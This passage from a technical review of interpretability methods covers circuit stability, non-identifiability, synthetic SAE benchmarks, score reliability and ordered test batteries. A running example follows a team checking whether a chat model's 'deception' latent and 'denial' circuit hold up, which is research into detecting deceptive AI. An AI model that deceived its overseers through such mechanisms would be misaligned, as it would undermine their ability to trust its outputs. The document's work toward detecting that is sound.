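### Counting how often an edge survives

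One response to unstable circuits is to report how often each edge appears. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, so the method applies directly to circuits of latents. It builds one graph for a prompt and prunes it under *B* different settings. The stability of an edge is the share of the pruned graphs that contain it:

$$s(e)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[e\in E^{(b)}\big]$$

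Edges with a stability of 1 are core, those from 0.5 up to 1 are contingent, and those below 0.5 are noise. With nine settings, core edges survive all nine, contingent edges survive five to eight, and noise edges survive four or fewer.

If the settings run from strict to lenient so that each pruned graph contains the one before, the core is identical to the strictest graph and the other settings add nothing. Parekh avoids this by varying two thresholds in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few latents with many edges and another keeps many latents with few edges.

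On 50 short factual prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. It retained 81% of the total edge weight on Gemma and 89% on Llama. On Gemma, the core retained more than random edges from that larger set on 37 of the 50 prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 with five. Random edges did better on most prompts with five settings, so the core's advantage depends on the choice of settings.

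A causal test was more favourable. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived at least once.

Stability in CIRCUS partly measures influence. The settings prune edges by influence, so the most influential edges survive the most settings almost by definition. Edges that survived 25 settings had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived one. In an analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between stability and the estimated effect of ablation was only 0.29. Parekh also points out that the scores do not control the false discovery rate, unlike the statistical method that inspired them, because the researcher chooses the settings instead of sampling them at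 random.

Every setting prunes the same graph from the same transcoder, so a shortcut the transcoder has learned can survive every setting and count as core. An edge can also be wrongly labeled "noise", because it may drop out whenever an equally good alternative stays in.

### Different circuits with similar accuracy

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence that unstable edges can matter. They studied a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and should predict "D". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches in every condition for each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits.

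The circuits differed in structure. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and pairs from different bands had 0.366. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and a researcher could take it as evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Functional tests gave little support for that reading. On data from another search in the same band, a circuit had between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original accuracy on average. The researchers then took the core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, and added edges from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, while adding random edges raised it by one point. The added edges appear to include every edge of the circuit outside the core, although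 the paper describes them as unique to one band, because the gains equal the gap between the core and the full circuit.

The unstable edges therefore contribute to the circuit's accuracy, and their contribution is mostly not specific to a band. Strict consensus, which keeps only the edges found in every condition, can discard most of that accuracy. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest.

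The agreement in function is limited, because circuits found on more common words cannot fully substitute for those found on rarer words. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the smaller ones.

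Excluding the smallest model, pairs of circuits were also both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. Circuits with accuracies of 88% to 96% would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so these figures don't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. The circuits' similar accuracy doesn't by itself support the claim of "one mechanism", although the paper also reports that swapping internal representations between bands left the behaviour intact.

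A control experiment makes the absence of specialisation more credible. The researchers trained small models on a task where one cue required copying and another required recalling a memorised answer. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests found differences in structure and function.

They also show that a common shortcut hides these differences. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the core's accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. Marks and colleagues compute their faithfulness score for latents by ablating the nodes outside the circuit, so it too tests the choice of latents more than the edges between them.

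It is still unknown whether circuits of latents vary in the same way. Latents might remove some of the ambiguity that arises because a single attention head can have several functions. But a dictionary with split or overlapping latents could contain more interchangeable routes than a graph of heads.

### When the data can't pick out one circuit

More data reduces sampling noise but can't distinguish between circuits that all fit every possible input, a problem called non-identifiability. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that enumerated every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. The study found several error-free circuits for the same network, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

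A made-up network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The network answers 1 if $h_1+h_2+h_3-2h_4$ is more than ½.

| *a*, *b* | $h_1+h_2$ | $h_3-2h_4$ | Total | Answer |
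|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two units give the right answer on every input when the last two are set to zero, and vice versa. Each pair needs both of its units, and the pairs share none, so their overlap is 0. There are only four possible inputs, so no further data could favour one pair.

When a search removes units one at a time, the order in which it tries them determines which pair it keeps. If it tries $h_1$ and $h_2$ first, it can remove both but must then keep $h_3$ and $h_4$, and vice versa. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that small differences in word frequency influence the result of their own search in a similar way.

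The interpretation is ambiguous too. The last two units could be described as computing "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the number of 1s is odd". These descriptions agree on all four input combinations and would differ only if the network had a third input.

Removing either pair alone leaves the behaviour intact, but removing both destroys it. Neither pair is therefore the complete circuit. An accurate report would describe two routes through the network rather than call one of them "the" circuit.

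### Instability from chance or from redundancy

Méloux and colleagues stress that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because finite samples and approximate scores also make circuits change. The important test is whether the different versions still work, and on which inputs.

| Result when the circuits differ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every version stays faithful on new data, and each works on the inputs used to find the others | Redundant routes, or near ties at the cut-off |
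| Removing one version leaves the behaviour, and removing all of them destroys it | Redundant routes |
| Faithfulness falls on new data or reworded prompts | The search fitted its sample, so the circuit may be spurious |
| The edges that change add no more than random edges do | Those edges are noise |
| Each version works only on its own kind of input | The model uses different mechanisms for different inputs |

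Stability is not proof of the opposite, because a circuit, like a latent, can recur through a bias that every run shares.

The team studying the chat model could draw 999 random circuits from latents active on its transcripts, each with as many latents per layer as its own circuit, and check whether any reach that circuit's faithfulness of 0.85. It could then resample the forty transcripts and repeat the search. If the "denial" latent is missing from half the new circuits, the team should check what replaces it. If a second latent also responds to denials and restores the answer "No" when "denial" is ablated, that would suggest the two are redundant, and the team could report them as a group. If nothing replaces "denial" and faithfulness is unchanged, it was probably never a necessary step, and the explanation that deception works through denial loses its support.

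## How are the tests checked, and how are they combined into a battery?

A test can wrongly pass a phantom feature or spurious circuit, or wrongly reject a real one. To measure how often each error happens, researchers need cases with known answers, and an ordinary language model doesn't provide any. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question which set of "stress tests" could reliably detect interpretability illusions. For now, researchers use three substitutes: artificial activations, a well-studied task with labelled inputs, and networks built to contain a known circuit.

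### Artificial activations

Most of the toy models described so far have only a handful of features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a much larger one, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common features occur in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 features form 128 trees, in which a child occurs only with its parent and siblings never occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

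The benchmark has two main measures of recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) works like PW-MCC, but it pairs the latents with true features instead of another SAE's latents. Unpaired features don't count toward the score. The other measure matches each latent to its closest feature and calculates the latent's F1 score for detecting that feature.

The two measures detect different faults. If a latent has exactly the right direction but fires on only half of the inputs that contain its feature, and on no others, its similarity is 1 but its F1 is 0.67. Twenty copies of one accurate latent would all have a high F1, but MCC would match only one of them to the feature.

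The best SAE design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. However, the classifiers were trained with labels, which an SAE never has.

Explained variance was again a poor measure of how well an SAE recovered the features. A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the feature directions overlap more, it explained even more variance and recovered the features even worse.

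### A task with labelled inputs

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary from real activations. They used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified what the model needs to know: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each possible value *v* of these attributes, they computed a direction from the average activation:

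$$\mathbf{u}_v=\text{mean}(\mathbf{a}\mid v)-\text{mean}(\mathbf{a})$$

Adding the three relevant directions to the overall mean approximates the activation on any prompt. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, a researcher subtracts the "Mary" direction and adds the "Alice" direction. More than 80% of the time, such edits gave the same prediction as copying in activations from a prompt that contained the new value. A good sparse dictionary for this task therefore exists, so if an SAE does badly, it can't be because the model lacks such structure.

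Makelov and colleagues then ran three tests on SAEs. First, they checked whether the model could do the task with only the SAE's reconstruction, and whether it failed without that reconstruction. Second, they counted how many latents they had to change to edit one attribute. Third, they checked whether individual latents matched the attributes. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did worse than the reference dictionary. With SAEs trained on general text, they often had to change 32 or more latents before an edit had a noticeable effect.

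As a null model, they also trained SAEs on the task with frozen random decoder directions. These gave much less control than ordinary task SAEs, so the editing test can detect a bad dictionary. But the random-direction SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on general text, the kind researchers normally use. The researchers hadn't tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better-tuned ones might do better.

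The reference dictionary also revealed real features that the SAEs missed and that checks on existing latents could not have found. In one attention head, the indirect object and the repeated name affected the answer about equally, but the SAEs learned latents for many indirect objects and only a few repeated names. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

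This approach requires a task that researchers already understand well. It could also penalise a correct dictionary that divides the task into different concepts from the ones researchers use. The editing test reduces that risk by choosing latents separately for each prompt, without using labels.

### Networks with known circuits

Circuit tests can be checked on networks whose circuits are known by construction, such as those compiled from programs with Tracr. A good test should accept the program's circuit and reject altered versions with a missing edge, an unnecessary edge or a shortcut. The two compiled circuits that Shi and colleagues examined passed their tests. This shows that the tests can accept a true circuit, but it does not measure how often they would accept a false one. Error rates may also be higher in language models, because they perform many computations at once, while a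 compiled network does only what its program specifies.

The code that runs a test also needs checking. Bal wrote 37 checks, including small cases that can be solved by hand. For example, if ablating a latent changes its target and one other output equally, the specificity must be exactly 1. A latent that never fires must score 0. A similar case with a latent pointing away from its feature would reveal the sign error in Bal's original steering measure.

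### How reliable are the standard scores?

Chanin (2026) audited six scores from SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Four are already familiar: auto-interpretability, RAVEL, and two versions of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and one with 113. The other two build on the work of Marks and colleagues. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) turns SHIFT into a score for how much bias an ablation removes. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as a detector for nurses, and checks whether this degrades that classifier more than it degrades detectors for other professions.

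To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

$$2.776\times\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the gap is reliable at the 95% level. The factor 2.776 allows for the fact that *s* comes from only five runs.

A steady score may still fail to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin therefore trained four very different SAEs and divided the spread of their average scores by the fluctuation in each SAE's score during training. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench and computed the rank correlation between each score and MCC to see whether the scores measure quality.

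| Score | Smallest reliable gap | Ratio of signal to noise | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.004 to 0.008 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 0.49 to 0.87, from one synthetic test for both versions |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.012 to 0.035 | 1.8 to 4.2 | As above |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 | 2.6 | No test possible |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.016 | 1.8 | No test possible |
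| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | 1.5 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.04 | 1.1 to 1.6 | −0.03 |

The first column affects earlier comparisons. On one-latent probing, the trained SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* beat its best baseline by 0.03. This is less than 0.035, so single runs are not enough to tell which was better.

SCR and TPP have the most serious problems. With 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. On SCR with 10 latents, a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and activities, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends using neither metric. Sparse probing followed MCC better, but it hit a ceiling on the simplest tasks, where probes using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for nearly every SAE, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

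Developers usually compare SAEs that differ much less than these four. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed.

The synthetic test could not cover auto-interpretability or RAVEL, because artificial activations come with no text to describe and no language model to edit. Chanin tested them instead on a deliberately damaged SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling its decoder gave every latent the wrong output direction but left its activity unchanged. The combined RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Auto-interpretability stayed at 0.79, and both sparse probing scores were also unchanged, because none of these scores uses the decoder. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but this is weaker evidence that TPP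 is sensitive to the damage than it seems, because the intact SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.029. All six scores fell when the encoder was random.

### Error rates for single latents

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) proposes three rates for evaluating a test, because a score for a whole dictionary doesn't measure how often the test passes individual phantoms. The null acceptance rate is the share of known nulls that pass, and the positive acceptance rate is the share of known real cases that pass. The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that are also supported by a separate test of their implications.

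The paper applies them to SAEs for two small Pythia models. A latent passed the initial test if some next token was more than four times as common where the latent was active as in the text overall. All 16 null latents failed, but a test that accepted 17% of null latents on average would still reject all 16 about one time in twenty.

The separate test, ablation, supported a latent if ablating it harmed predictions of its associated token more than other predictions. Of the 405 latents with enough data, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The initial test therefore selects some latents with real effects, but ablation did not support most of those it selected.

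The ablation test may fail to support a latent even when the latent is real. To check this, the researchers ablated directions chosen with gradients because they should affect the relevant token. In two of the four settings, ablating these positive controls often had the wrong effect, so a latent's failure there is only weak evidence against it. In the other two, ablation detected 90% of the controls and supported 40% of the latents. Dividing 0.40 by 0.90 gives a corrected share of about 44%, assuming that real latents are as easy to detect as the gradient directions.

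### What does another test add?

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate latents, of which 250 are real features and 750 are phantoms. Each test passes 90% of the real ones and 30% of the phantoms. This invented example shows how much a second test's value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Tests that a latent must pass | Real features left | Phantoms left | Share real |
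|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| One | 225 | 225 | 50% |
| Two, with independent errors | 202.5 | 67.5 | 75% |
| Two, where the second passes 60% of the remaining phantoms | 202.5 | 135 | 60% |
| Two, where the second passes all the remaining phantoms | 202.5 | 225 | 47% |
| Three, with independent errors | 182 | 20 | 90% |

Suppose each test passes 90% of real latents and 30% of phantoms. If the tests' errors are independent, each test triples the odds that a surviving latent is real, so three tests raise the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, then 3:1, then 9:1. If the second test passes every phantom that passed the first, it removes only real latents, and the result is slightly worse than with one test.

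With the shuffled decoder, auto-interpretability and both versions of sparse probing missed the same fault, so passing all three is no better evidence that a latent's direction is right than passing one. To measure how often two tests miss the same faults, researchers should run both on the same known phantoms and count how many phantoms pass both. Agreement on ordinary latents isn't enough, since two tests can also agree because both are right.

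The result also depends on how many candidates are real to begin with. If only 50 of the 1,000 were real, just 32% of those that passed two independent tests would be real. More tests would raise that share, but each also rejects some real features. A real feature has only a 43% chance of passing eight such tests, so a strict battery can discard most of the real features.

### A battery in order of cost

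Before testing, researchers should state the claim, set the threshold for failure, and keep the data used to find a latent separate from the data used to test it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows this pattern on a small scale. It fixes its rules for association, selectivity and causal relevance, and compares each intervention with interventions on latents that fire about as often. The table extends this approach to the full set of tests.

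| Test | Claim | What counts as failure | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing on unseen text, near misses and paraphrases | The label describes when the latent is active | It misses the concept or fires on near misses too often | Whether the model learned or uses what the latent tracks |
| Correction for chance, fresh data and a word-count classifier | The latent is linked to the task | The link disappears, or word counts predict the task as well | A subtler cue that all the datasets share |
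| Partly random dictionary | Training the SAE found a better direction | The best latent in the random dictionary does as well | Merged or absorbed features |
| Untrained network | Training the model produced the latent's content | A matching latent appears there | A wrong label or direction for something the model did learn |
| Retrained SAEs, with new seeds and then a new design | The latent doesn't depend on one training run | No latent or group of latents replaces it | Faults that every run shares |
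| Ablation and steering | The output depends on the latent | Matched random latents have as much effect | Redundant routes, or a route the model doesn't normally use |
| Random circuits and repeated searches | The circuit is better than chance and doesn't depend on the sample | Random circuits are as faithful, or the circuit fails on new data | Another circuit that fits equally well |
| Interventions on intermediate steps | The model takes the proposed route | The steps don't respond as predicted | Steps missing from the graph, including choices made by attention |

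This order suits a search through many latents, because the same retrained baselines serve all of them, while ablation and steering have to be repeated for each one. The 36 hours of training for a set of partly random baselines, for example, come to about two minutes for each of 1,000 candidates. For a single latent, ablation and steering need only some extra runs of the model, so the team with the "deception" latent should do them before it retrains anything.

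Each test also needs a positive control. If steering along a direction known to matter doesn't change the output, then a latent's failure on the same test is not evidence against that latent. For circuits, researchers should repeat the analysis with every reasonable choice of settings, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that the written conclusion about a circuit changed in 73.2% of comparisons between two defensible settings.

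### Comparison with published frameworks

The mechanistic-validity criteria are the closest published equivalent to a battery. *Case Study: SAE Features* applies 27 of them to SAE latents, in five groups taken from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. It rates the evidence as weak in all five groups and places latents between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", the two lowest levels. The main gaps are that different methods may not find the same features, that retraining changes the features, and that researchers seldom rule out other labels for them.

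Some of its criteria would improve the battery. One is whether an effect grows steadily as steering gets stronger. Clamping a latent at five times its typical activity may produce a clear effect, and clamping it at ten times may produce incoherent text, but neither result shows what the latent does at its normal strength. Another is whether steering has side effects, such as making the model less fluent when steering with "deception". A third is whether a different method, such as a probe, finds the same direction.

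The criteria don't come with error rates, though, and they overlap. Disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds counts against latents under convergent validity, consistency and reliability, so adding up the verdicts would count one experiment three times. Some entries marked "not tested" have since been partly tested, for example with the near misses that Ma and colleagues wrote for reasoning latents.

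Other frameworks focus on what researchers report. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. An ablation study, for instance, might assume that zero is a sensible replacement value. Lin and Liu want researchers to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. The audits in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* use a language model to check whether a written explanation includes each required kind of evidence, which can reveal that a test is missing but not that it is unreliable.

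*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a broader definition, under which a valid explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. The battery's failure column contains such predictions. It is harder to test whether latents are real entities, because each comparison rules out only one way they might not be.

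### Where a battery can fail

Rare latents may never reach the later tests. In the Pythia ablation experiment, 195 of the 600 selected latents went untested, 191 because they had too few examples and four because they had no suitable control. Ablation supported about 30% of the 600, but the share would be 63% if all the untested latents had also gained support. Researchers should therefore report untested latents separately, especially in safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be uncommon.

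A null model can be too weak or too strong. The 16 nulls in that experiment were easy to reject. Even the one made by adding noise to a real latent had lost most of its link to a token, so it barely tested the limit. A null is too strong if it contains structure it should lack. Random networks with trained embeddings retain learned geography, and a Soft-Frozen Decoder can partly align with real features, so a real latent may score no better than either of these nulls. Using several nulls of different strengths shows where a result stops holding.

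When developers optimize for a test, they can produce dictionaries that pass it without being more accurate, as happened with the matching pursuit SAE and explained variance. An SAE trained to produce the same features on every run could pass the retraining test by learning the same wrong directions each time. Picking the highest-scoring SAE can also inflate scores. The best of ten equally good SAEs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average by luck, which is 0.034 on SCR with 500 latents. Keeping some tests out of development would guard against both problems.

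Error rates from artificial activations may not apply to real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in the artificial data. Their features are all straight directions, so the benchmark can't test how an SAE handles features that lie on a circle or other curved shape. They argue that an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. That seems reasonable for large failures, but the details of the artificial data can change the results. In the benchmark audit, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the features occurred or how much their strength varied.

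Compute limits the battery most on the largest models. The audit's reported experiments took roughly 700 to 850 GPU-hours, nearly all for a model with about two billion parameters, and Chanin estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much. Running the tests that need the least compute first reduces the total. In the invented example, only 450 of the 1,000 candidates would need a second test and 270 a third.

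Researchers can also run fewer interventions by stopping once the answer is clear. But if they check an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stop at the first good result, they will accept too many false claims. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the evaluation as a sequence of randomly chosen inputs and interventions, and uses intervals designed to remain valid no matter when the researcher stops. This reduces the number of interventions for each claim, but the random and retrained comparisons still require extra SAEs.
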